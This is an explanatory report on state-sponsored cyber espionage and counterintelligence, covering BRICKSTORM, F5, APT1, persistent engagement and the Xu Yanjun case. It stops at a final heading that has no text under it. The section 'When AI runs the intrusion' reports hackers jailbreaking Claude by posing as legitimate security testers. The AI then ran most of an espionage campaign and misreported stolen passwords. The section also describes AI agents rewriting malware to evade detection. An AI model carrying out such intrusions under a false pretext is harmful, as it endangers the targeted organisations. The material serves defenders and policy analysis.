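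In at least two cases, the intruders copied a virtual server that held passwords. They read the files directly from its disk without switching the copy on, so the security software inside it never ran. In one example log, the copying took less than five minutes, and the intruder deleted the copy about 28 minutes after starting. In several intrusions, they also logged in to internal code repositories with genuine passwords and downloaded whole collections of source code. This kind of theft can take just an afternoon, even if the intruder then stays for a year to collect new code.

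The long delay also undermines the Lockheed method. Hutchins and his co-authors warned that defenders who cannot reconstruct how an intruder delivered an attack cannot block that route next time. Kutscher says companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. If an intruder is discovered after 393 days, the logs of the initial break-in would have been deleted about ten months earlier. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, investigators could not determine how the intruders got in.

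Defenders could not rely on old indicators either. Yoder and colleagues found no control domain or malware sample that the intruders had used against more than one victim, so a list of addresses from one company would not have helped another. They recommend searching for behaviour instead. A firewall's management address, for instance, should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates or send crash reports, and it has little reason to log in to an employee's computer. Changing such behaviour would be much harder for the intruders than buying a new domain, because they use the appliances to reach other machines.

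One victim had already begun its investigation when the intruders installed another copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor, set to stay silent until a date months later. The company could have removed every active backdoor, seen no suspicious traffic and concluded that it was safe. Watching intruders is therefore dangerous if they are also monitoring the defender's response. Some victims found traces of the backdoor only in old backups, because the intruders had already deleted it from the infected machines.

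### The theft from F5

F5, an American company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect internet traffic for large organisations, discovered an intrusion in August 2025 and disclosed it that October, a delay the US Justice Department had allowed. F5 said that a state's hackers had kept long-term access to its product development systems and taken parts of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws it had not yet fixed. It did not name the state, but press reports linked the theft to China and to BRICKSTORM.

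F5 released patches for the flaws the thieves had learned about, and the stolen information about those flaws became less useful as customers installed them. The source code remained valuable because the thieves could search it for flaws that F5 had not found. F5 reported no sign that the intruders had altered its software, which the SVR had done to SolarWinds' software. However, F5's products sit at the edge of other organisations' networks, where the BRICKSTORM intruders preferred to hide. Three weeks before F5's disclosure, Yoder and her colleagues had warned that intruders might be stealing from technology companies partly to find new zero-days and reach those companies' customers.

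### When AI runs the intrusion

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that hackers it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers divided the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few.

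Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified victims. Some security researchers complained that it had published no indicators of compromise, which left other defenders with nothing specific to look for and gave outsiders no way to verify what Anthropic reported.

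Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that criminals, politically motivated hackers and other states have since run similar operations. One group's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until the products no longer recognised it.

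This weakens the economic argument behind the kill chain. Lockheed's intruder probably kept the same backdoor because building a new one would have taken time and money, and with an AI agent it takes much less of both. The change is only partial, because rewriting a program changes its fingerprint but not necessarily what it has to do. A spy who wants a company's email still has to read it, and defenders can look for that activity.

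AI also shortens the time defenders have. In one of Anthropic's cases, extortionists went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that another criminal, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. By the timing condition, a company whose analysts review alerts the next morning will be too late.

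Patches can also help attackers. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which covers a Google report of November 2026, describes AI agents that compare a program before and after an update, find the flaw the update fixed, and write and test an attack on it. When a company like F5 releases a patch, attackers can therefore use it to work out how to attack customers who are slow to install it.

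Not all of the recent acceleration comes from AI. Criminals who break in often hand over access to a second group that carries out the extortion. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, but Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's tools in advance. He says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Anthropic selected its newer cases, which run to August 2026, as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they usually do. The speed figures also mainly cover attacks by criminals, who want to finish before anyone notices, whereas a spy may use AI to copy a file within hours and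 still stay for months.

AI-run intrusions give defenders one advantage. Intruders usually prepare their tools where nobody else can see them, but if they use a commercial AI model, its provider can observe part of the work. Anthropic could act against GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its service. Intruders can avoid this by running a model whose weights are free to download. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, has installed such models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The AI provider can't observe this work, but the victim might notice it because the model is running on its computers and at its expense.

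### AI models and source code as targets

According to Infosecurity Magazine, UNC6508 has also sought to steal AI research from academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* adds that the group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year. Google's threat intelligence group reported on 8 September 2026 that both spies and extortionists had increasingly targeted proprietary AI models and research in the second quarter of the year.

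Extortionists have stolen models, prompts, source code and related research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. One group stole a healthcare organisation's drug research and AI model and threatened to publish both. Google's report, as quoted by CNN, lists model weights among the "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft".

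These findings show that intruders want AI models and have taken some, but a hospital's model is much less valuable than a leading AI company's, and probably less well protected. Extortion cases are also easier to count because the thief tells the victim what he has taken. A state service that copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the victim would have to discover the theft on its own.

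## Disruption by governments: the APT1 exposure, the 2015 US-China agreement and persistent engagement

A company can remove a state's hackers from its network, but it cannot make the state stop sending them. Between 2013 and 2015 the United States tried to make China stop, an effort that began with a private company's report.

### Naming an army unit

Mandiant's *APT1*, published in February 2013, describes intrusions into 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006 by a hacking group the company called APT1. The group took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, business plans and executives' email. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months. It kept access for an average of 356 days among the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure this, and in one case for almost five years, returning periodically to collect more.

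Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which had a 12-storey building in Shanghai. Over two years, its analysts saw the intruders log in to their own servers 1,905 times. In more than 97 per cent of these sessions, the intruders used Shanghai internet addresses and computers with keyboards set to simplified Chinese. Intruders can fake a keyboard setting, but it would be hard to do so in almost every session. The unit also required its staff to know English and computer operations, and 87 per cent of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language. The one alternative Mandiant acknowledged, which it thought unlikely, was that a second large, secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

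Mandiant had usually kept such findings private, and it expected that publishing them would lead the unit to change its methods and become harder to track. It released more than 3,000 indicators anyway, so that other organisations could search their own networks, and hoped to make the unit's operations more expensive, at least temporarily.

Because all of Mandiant's evidence was unclassified, American officials could discuss the accusation in public without revealing a source of their own, which they could not do with Venona. The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees soon endorsed the accusation, while China's foreign ministry called it irresponsible. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks shifted attention to American spying and weakened Washington's position.

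### Charging officers who would not come to court

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts, the first American charges against state employees for hacking of this kind. U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims:

| Victim | Its dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
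| --- | --- | --- |
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear power plants there | Pipe designs and senior managers' emails |
| SolarWorld | A trade case over cheap solar panels | Thousands of files on costs, production and legal advice |
| U.S. Steel | A trade case against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | A joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state company | Passwords or other credentials for almost every employee |
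| United Steelworkers union | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
| Alcoa | A partnership with a state company | Thousands of emails, including discussions of the deal |

Only Westinghouse and SolarWorld lost much that an engineer could use. Most of the other stolen information would help someone in a negotiation or a lawsuit, or help the hackers break in further. A negotiating position loses most of its value once the deal is signed, so hackers have to steal it quickly for it to be useful.

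The Justice Department issued "wanted" posters of the five indicted PLA officers, according to PBS. China did not hand them over, and none has stood trial in the United States. The charges limited where the officers could safely travel and showed Beijing that American investigators could identify individual officers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) describes the case as part of an attempt to establish an international norm against spying for commercial gain.

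Prosecution works better when the suspect can be arrested. Later in 2014 the Justice Department charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, over the theft of data on the C-17, F-22 and F-35 military aircraft, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Belgium arrested the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun in 2018, which made it possible to try him.

### The agreement of September 2015

In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. By September newspapers were reporting that the government was preparing to use it against China. On 25 September, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (Conventus Law, 2015). The two countries also promised to answer each other's requests for help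 with malicious cyber activity. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well this was working.

The pledge applied only to theft by hacking, and only when it was done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each state could still hack the other for military or political secrets, and China could still recruit a company's employees to steal its secrets. The American rule was the reverse of Pierre Marion's, which allowed commercial theft from an ally but ruled out political spying.

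Much technology has both military and commercial uses, which makes a breach of the 2015 agreement hard to prove. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the example of a group that collected data about navigational software at an American technology company. The data could have gone to the PLA or to a Chinese manufacturer, and an outsider could tell which only by seeing how China used it.

### What FireEye counted

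FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, tried to measure the agreement's effect. It reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted how many networks they were inside each month from February 2013 to May 2016. It found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

The monthly count fell by 90 per cent in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The count dropped further before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline, although the pressure that led to it might have.

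Hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of these groups entered four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no theft there. Another group first broke into an American software company in 2012, then returned in 2014 and 2016 for files on the same navigation project.

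### Why the count fell

FireEye credited several causes without separating their effects. Kevin Mandia, who had founded Mandiant and now ran FireEye, cited embarrassment over the 2013 report and the indictments, according to NDTV. He had an interest in that explanation because his company had written the report. But the decline started at about the time of the indictments, so the timing supports his explanation better than it supports the 2015 agreement.

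Changes inside China may also have reduced intrusions. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business. At the end of 2015 he moved the PLA's cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force. Fewer units hacking for their own profit would mean fewer intrusions, whatever Washington did. Some of the groups may have spent 2014 and 2015 reorganising and returned more selective. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from companies by breaking into the firms that ran their computers, a less conspicuous route than attacking the companies directly. The prosecutors linked the men to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, rather than to the PLA.

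Some groups may simply have become better at hiding. After a public report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, the group replaced many of its tools and made some of the new ones harder to detect. But another group used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016, so the move to better concealment was not general. FireEye saw no sign of a coordinated shift.

The blogger at emptywheel objected that FireEye gave little detail about where the decline had occurred, and that its counts might rise as companies discovered older intrusions. Suppose that spying never declined, and that defenders find half of the remaining undiscovered intrusions every 12 months. A study would then capture only a small part of the most recent intrusions, as the middle column below shows. The last column assumes that finding half takes five months, close to the median dwell time for 2015.

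| Time before the study ended | Share found, if half take 12 months | Share found, if half take 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 75% | 96% |
| 12 months | 50% | 81% |
| 6 months | 29% | 56% |
| 1 month | 6% | 13% |

Under either assumption, a constant level of spying would appear to fall by around 90 per cent over two years. But with the faster rate of discovery, nearly all of the apparent fall comes in the last 12 months, whereas the decline FireEye saw began a year before that. FireEye also monitored many of its customers continuously, so it would have found some intrusions almost at once. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, but a real decline in 2014 and 2015 is likely.

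### Did the theft resume?

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China "continues its policy and practice" of breaking into American companies for commercial secrets, according to Asia Times. President Donald Trump cited the intrusions in a memorandum on tariffs published in the Federal Register (2018). That November the Trade Representative reported that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

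The Trade Representative was arguing for tariffs, and other departments were more cautious. In July 2018, the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that November that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. His account fits FireEye's evidence of a smaller and more careful effort. The United States had probably reduced theft for a few years, though some of that reduction would have happened anyway.

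### Persistent engagement

By 2018 the American military had adopted a different approach. Deterrence means threatening a punishment severe enough that an attacker decides not to try. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that this cannot work against everyday hacking. Each theft is too small to justify war or another major response from the United States, and its rivals know it, although many thefts together may shift the balance of power.

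Fischerkeller and Harknett also argued that computer networks differ from territory. Two armies can stay behind a border for decades, and a quiet border shows that deterrence is working. Networks are always connected, new flaws appear constantly, and a state that waits for an attack lets its rival choose the time and place. They called this "constant contact". But they thought deterrence still discouraged cyber-attacks destructive enough to count as acts of war.

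US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks, set out the resulting doctrine in its 2018 vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. "Persistent engagement" means contesting hostile operations continuously, before, during and after an intrusion. "Defending forward" means doing this as close as possible to where the operation starts, usually outside American networks. Cyber Command disrupts servers that hackers use and publishes samples of their malware. Its "hunt forward" teams search other governments' networks, at those governments' invitation, and can find tools that a rival has not yet used against the United States.

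Persistent engagement is meant to make rivals spend more of their time on repairs and defence. Suppose a hacking group's tools and servers last L months before a defender exposes them, and the group needs R months to replace them. The group can operate for a fraction L/(L + R) of the time. If its tools last 12 months and take three to replace, the fraction is 80 per cent. If constant disruption cuts their life to three months, it falls to 50 per cent. But if AI agents reduce the replacement time to two weeks, it rises to about 86 per cent, even though the disruption continues. Faster rebuilding therefore weakens persistent engagement in the same way as it weakens Lockheed's method.

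Fischerkeller and Harknett also hoped that, through continuous contact, states would learn over time which operations the other side would tolerate and settle into competition short of armed conflict.

### The critics

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, warned in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that persistent engagement may make adversaries more aggressive. A state that finds American hackers inside its network cannot easily tell whether they are there to stop an intrusion or to prepare an attack. It may enter more American networks to protect itself, and each government can sincerely call its own moves defensive. Supporters of the doctrine reply that years of cyber operations have rarely led to military retaliation. That record is reassuring, but it mostly covers periods when the states involved had other reasons to avoid a war.

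The evidence that persistent engagement works is also thin. Its successes are mostly classified, and nobody can count the intrusions that did not happen. American newspapers reported that Cyber Command briefly interrupted the work of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, by cutting off its internet access around the 2018 congressional elections. Two years after the doctrine appeared, a private company, not the government, found the SolarWinds backdoor. The SolarWinds operation was the kind of long espionage campaign the doctrine was meant to make difficult, though one failure does not discredit a doctrine that was never expected to stop every intrusion.

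Hackers often rent or hijack computers in third countries, some of them American allies. In 2016 Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers abroad, including some in Germany, after American officials argued over whether to tell the host governments. Max Smeets, in *US Cyber Strategy of Persistent Engagement & Defend Forward* (2020), pointed out that such operations can damage an ally's trust and disrupt its intelligence collection if it was watching the same server. He suggested that allies agree in advance on when one may act in another's networks. This seems sensible, although warning an ally before an operation takes time and the warning can leak.

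### Removing malware with a warrant

Governments can also remove malware from computers in their own country, with a judge's permission. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Most owners did not know it was there. Prosecutors said that hackers paid by the Chinese government had used this version since at least 2014 against governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents.

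The computers infected with PlugX regularly contacted one internet address for instructions. Sekoia, a French security company, had gained control of that address and found that PlugX would delete itself on command, but it could not lawfully send that command to strangers' computers on its own. French police therefore led an international operation, and American judges issued nine warrants for the computers in the United States, the first in August 2024. The FBI tested the command beforehand to check that it removed nothing else, and told the owners through their internet providers.

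According to the court papers, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. The figures are hard to compare because one computer can use many addresses over a year. This version of PlugX also spread through USB sticks, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected. The hackers had also had ten years before the operation to take what they wanted.

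### What a company may not do

A company that finds its stolen designs on a foreign server cannot legally break in to delete them. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it an offence to enter a computer without permission, and neither has an exception for victims of theft. A 2017 bill in Congress would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or destroy their stolen files, after informing the FBI, but it did not become law.

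The main argument against a right to strike back is that the attacking computer may belong to another victim. One group in FireEye's study stopped attacking American organisations but kept breaking into American servers, apparently to use them against targets elsewhere. A company that struck back at the address in its logs could damage an innocent firm's systems. It could also alert an intruder whom a government was watching, or provoke a foreign state it could not negotiate with.

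A company can publish what it knows, as Mandiant did, or go to court. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained court orders transferring domains that state hackers were using, which cuts the link between the hackers and the infected computers. But only a state can arrest or expel someone, impose sanctions, or enter a foreign service's network, so a company that wants any of these has to persuade a government to act. Clifford Stoll spent months finding an agency that would take his case.

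### What governments offer AI developers

American and British agencies mostly offer AI developers advice, testing and warnings. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and published guidance with the FBI and foreign partners in 2024 on running AI systems securely. The guidance recommends storing model weights in an isolated area, but it is mainly for organisations that run models made by others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published guidelines for developers and runs a free service that warns organisations of signs of compromise on their networks. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises technology companies on insiders, visitors and investors. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test leading models, but mainly to assess what the models can do.

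Arnold, a political scientist, thinks much more is needed. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares leading AI laboratories with private nuclear facilities and argues that a company cannot be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service. For the riskiest models, Arnold wants data centres that the government audits, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He also supported a bill that would have the NSA's centre write a security "playbook" for AI. Arnold is right that prosecution after a theft comes too late to protect a model. But the vetting behind a clearance can fail, as it did when the state cleared Klaus Fuchs. Bringing companies that hire worldwide under such a system would also take years.

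A more modest proposal, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe in *AI Integrity*, is a centre where companies and government agencies exchange warnings. Its members would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the large cloud companies, the NSA and the FBI. The agencies would supply profiles of foreign hackers, unpublished software flaws and alerts about operations under way, and the companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also calls for an information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne note that it would serve industries that use AI, such as power and banking, and not the companies that build AI.

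One legal difficulty with the proposal is that competitors who exchange information can break antitrust law. The existing protection for sharing cybersecurity warnings may not cover attacks specific to AI, such as planting harmful examples in training data, so Banerjee and Aarne want the government to state explicitly that it does. AI companies already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but without the government's intelligence or that protection.

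The value of sharing would depend heavily on what the members shared. One BRICKSTORM victim's indicators would not have helped the next, but a description of how the intruders moved from an appliance to a server might have. Agencies would also have to decide how much to reveal, since a spy inside any member company could report back what the others knew, as Philby did with Venona.

### Unfilled posts at the FBI

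In the United States, a company that suspects foreign espionage will usually call the FBI. Citing five anonymous sources, NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) reports that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices have only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled, and that several offices have halved the number of squads. The sources said nobody had ordered a cut, but field offices had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration, which the bureau's director, Kash Patel, had made priorities, and had not replaced them.

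The FBI called the report false and said it had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. Both accounts could be accurate, because that figure includes staff from other agencies and local police and does not show how many of the FBI's own posts are filled. Reporter Ryan Lucas said in a broadcast that the bureau as a whole had lost more than 1,500 special agents under the present administration (transcript in Lucas (2026), *FBI teams that investigate foreign espionage hit by cuts, NPR finds*). If Ehrman is right that a counterintelligence officer needs one to five years to learn the job, the FBI cannot quickly replace the agents it lost who worked on espionage.

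Patel told Congress that the FBI had arrested more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies than ever before, a claim NPR could not verify. Arrests are also a poor measure. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many people the country had expelled and how many networks the FBI had exposed and stopped. By that standard, Ghost Stories looked like a failure for most of its decade because the FBI deliberately left the spies in place.

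### Should a rival see something?

Some espionage may also be worth allowing, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may assume the worst and rush to match it. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missiles and not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check on the other. They accepted this spying because neither would have trusted the agreement without it.

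The same could apply to AI. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that an American company was weeks from a decisive breakthrough, they might abandon safety precautions or try to sabotage it. Knowing the truth would make both less likely. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an agreement to limit dangerous AI work would also need evidence, because each side might gain by cheating.

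Unlike someone who photographs a missile from a satellite, a spy who copies a model's weights to learn what the model can do also acquires the model. Intelligence may alarm a government rather than reassure it if its rival really is ahead. An intelligence service that can read a laboratory's files may also be able to alter them. Governments are reluctant to reveal evidence from spies, so it is hard to use in settling a dispute about compliance.

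Scher and Thiergart describe ways to reassure a rival without handing over the technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could prevent their use in a large training run while still allowing their use for answering users' questions. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could support many kinds of checks. Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but most of the technical methods need years of development, and all of them require more cooperation than the United States and China have so far.

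Until then, a rival will learn what it can by other means. An American company loses little if China knows the size of its data centres or roughly when it is training a new model, and some of this is visible by satellite. The company does not have the same reason to tolerate the loss of its model weights or methods.

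## Recruiting employees: GE Aviation and the arrest of Xu Yanjun

A foreign service can get past a company's network defences by recruiting someone who already has a password. Xu Yanjun did this for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which he joined in 2003. He became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), the opinion in which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, describes his methods.

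Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. Xu often called himself Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association. Before a visit, Chinese aviation specialists told him which technology they wanted. They then met the visitor, and afterwards assessed what they had learned and what to ask next. Soviet ministries had requested and evaluated the material Line X collected in much the same way, but Xu's specialists could question the source in person. Xu's targets included staff of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

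### An invitation to Nanjing

In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng contacted David Zheng on LinkedIn. Zheng was an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines, a technology that gave GE a significant advantage over its competitors. Chen said he ran the international exchange office at an aeronautical university in Nanjing and invited Zheng to speak there. Zheng was planning to visit family in China and agreed to give a talk in May.

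Zheng warned Chen that he could not discuss his own work or share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five of its training files to his personal computer without permission. American law restricted the export of all five. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to be from "Qu Hui", and Xu invited him to come back.

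The FBI began investigating the trip and alerted GE. The court's opinion does not explain how the FBI learned of it. Agents interviewed Zheng that November, about eight months after the first message. He agreed to cooperate and later signed an agreement that protected him from prosecution.

At the FBI's direction, Zheng told Chen and Xu that he was interested in another exchange. Xu asked for a list of every file on his work computer and explained step by step how to produce one. GE prepared an altered list for Zheng to send. Xu also sent Zheng a list of "domestic requirements" and warned him not to send sensitive material from his GE email address.

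Zheng then said he could not visit China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe. Xu agreed to meet him there, asked him to bring his work computer, and told him to copy the files to a portable drive before he left. Zheng insisted on Belgium, and Xu suggested a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see them.

In April 2018 Belgian police, acting on an FBI request, arrested Xu and an MSS colleague. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. The police also found photographs of Zheng and his family, and handwritten questions about the fan blades with a diagram. The two men had four phones, three of which contained messages about Xu's attempts to target other companies. Someone in China noticed the arrest and soon wiped the fourth phone remotely.

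### Evidence that a court could use

Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The controlled contact had produced messages that prosecutors could show to a jury, so they did not need a confession or a secret source, unlike in the cases of Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation* reports that China called the charges a "pure fabrication".

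Xu argued that he had wanted only public information. The prosecution called James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, who testified that Xu's behaviour was typical of an officer recruiting a spy. The judge told the jurors to disregard anything Olson said about what Xu intended. The remaining evidence of his intent was the alias, the cover story, the empty drives and the request for Zheng's files. The jury convicted him on all four counts in November 2021, and the appeal court later considered that evidence ample.

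The judge then had to put a price on a theft that had failed. GE estimated that developing one engine cost $107 million, but the judge used the profit that GE might have lost to a Chinese competitor. He assumed that the competitor would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year:

1% × about $5 billion in annual profit ≈ $50 million.

Xu's lawyers argued that the figure should be zero because any future loss was speculative. The appeals court called the calculation conservative. The calculation is conservative about the size and length of the loss, but it also assumes that China could have turned the files into an engine airlines would buy, which would have been difficult and slow.

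In November 2022 the judge sentenced Xu to 20 years. Two years later the United States sent him home in an exchange in which China freed three Americans. He had spent about six years and eight months in custody, a third of his sentence.

The arrest therefore removed one officer for a few years. Its more lasting benefits were the information on the phones and the protection of the fan-blade design. The court record does not show that Xu obtained the design or the five training files. Detection came early enough to meet the timing condition because recruitment is slow. Xu was still working on his first large delivery a year after the LinkedIn message, whereas a hacker with a stolen password can copy files in an afternoon.

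### Where GE could have noticed

Olson testified that all intelligence services recruit spies through the same series of steps, which he called the "recruitment cycle". The GE case fits a simplified version:

| Step | What Xu and his colleagues did | What the company could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting | Looked for people with useful knowledge, generally with a connection to China | Almost nothing |
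| Flattering invitation | Asked Zheng to lecture at a university | Only what Zheng reported |
| Small payment | Paid for the visit and gave him $3,500 | Only what Zheng declared |
| First limited request | Asked for a list of his files | A long file list leaving by email |
| Request for secrets | Asked for his work computer and copies of the files | Bulk copying to a portable drive |

Spotting potential recruits leaves the fewest traces because it can rely on public information. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who worked for Xu's branch of the MSS, bought background reports on engineers and scientists in the United States whom the branch might recruit. Their employers would have had no way to detect these purchases.

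Zheng's copying of the five files was probably the first sign on GE's own systems, but it was a weak one because engineers open training material all the time. If Zheng had told GE about the talk, the same download would have stood out, and someone could have asked him what he planned to say in Nanjing. Requiring employees to declare invitations can make computer alerts much more useful.

Catching the approach early also helps because each step an employee takes makes the next one harder to report. By June 2017 Zheng had hidden an invitation, copied restricted files and accepted cash, so he could not have reported Xu without reporting himself.

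A recruited employee can also help hackers break in. In a separate 2018 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that officers of the Jiangsu branch had recruited two employees at a French engine maker's office in Suzhou, and that one of them planted malware on a company computer. An employee in that position could skip most of the steps in Lockheed's kill chain.

### What cooperation required of GE

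GE worked with the FBI and tolerated contact between Zheng, its employee, and Xu, a foreign intelligence officer, for about five months. Many companies would dismiss an engineer after discovering that he had secretly lectured in China and copied restricted files. Dismissing Zheng would have protected GE from him but left Xu free to approach another engineer, who might have said nothing.

This was safe only while GE controlled what Zheng handed over. Even a list of file names can reveal which projects exist and help a spy decide what to ask for next. But the list was easier to falsify than the doctored technology in the Farewell case. Soviet engineers could test a machine, while Xu's specialists could not check a file name until they had the file. The list still had to look like the contents of a fan-blade engineer's computer, so the FBI needed help from people at GE who knew the work.

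Secrecy inside the company matters just as much. A colleague who knew about the operation could have warned Xu, but without being told, someone might have reported Zheng or locked his account at the wrong moment. Managers therefore have to tell only the few people who could otherwise disrupt the operation by accident.

Zheng was the hardest part of the operation to replace, because Xu already trusted him and no FBI agent could have taken over his identity. The promise not to prosecute gave Zheng a reason to help, but it also meant that nobody would be punished for the five files. That exchange was worthwhile for the government and GE. The danger to Zheng was a more serious drawback, because he had relatives in China and Xu had photographs of his family. A company cannot protect an employee's relatives abroad, so it should never press anyone into this role.

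An AI company would find such an operation harder to control, because a training method may be short enough to explain in conversation. GE could edit a list before Zheng sent it, but it could not have edited what he said in person. An AI company would probably have to keep the contact in writing and end it before the employee met the recruiter without police nearby. It would also need an FBI squad with time to run the case, which may be hard to find given the reported staff shortages.

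### Approaches through job sites

Chen's message was an early example of a method security services now warn about regularly. In 2021 MI5 said fake online profiles linked to hostile states had been used to approach at least 10,000 people in Britain over five years. In 2023 its head said Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in April 2025 that foreign services, particularly China's, were posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former government employees. That November MI5 told members of Parliament that the MSS was using two recruiters' profiles on LinkedIn to reach people in British politics.

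These figures count approaches, most of which probably failed. Sending a message takes almost no effort, so an intelligence service can contact hundreds of people and concentrate on the few who answer. A convincing offer may ask for a short paper on a public subject at an unusually high fee, which looks much like real consulting work.

British guidance tells people to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the threat, report it and remove the contact. The order of the last two steps matters because an employee who deletes the contact first may destroy evidence and close a channel the authorities could have used, as the FBI used Zheng's. It would be better to leave the message unanswered until a security officer has seen it.

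### Reporting rules that people will use

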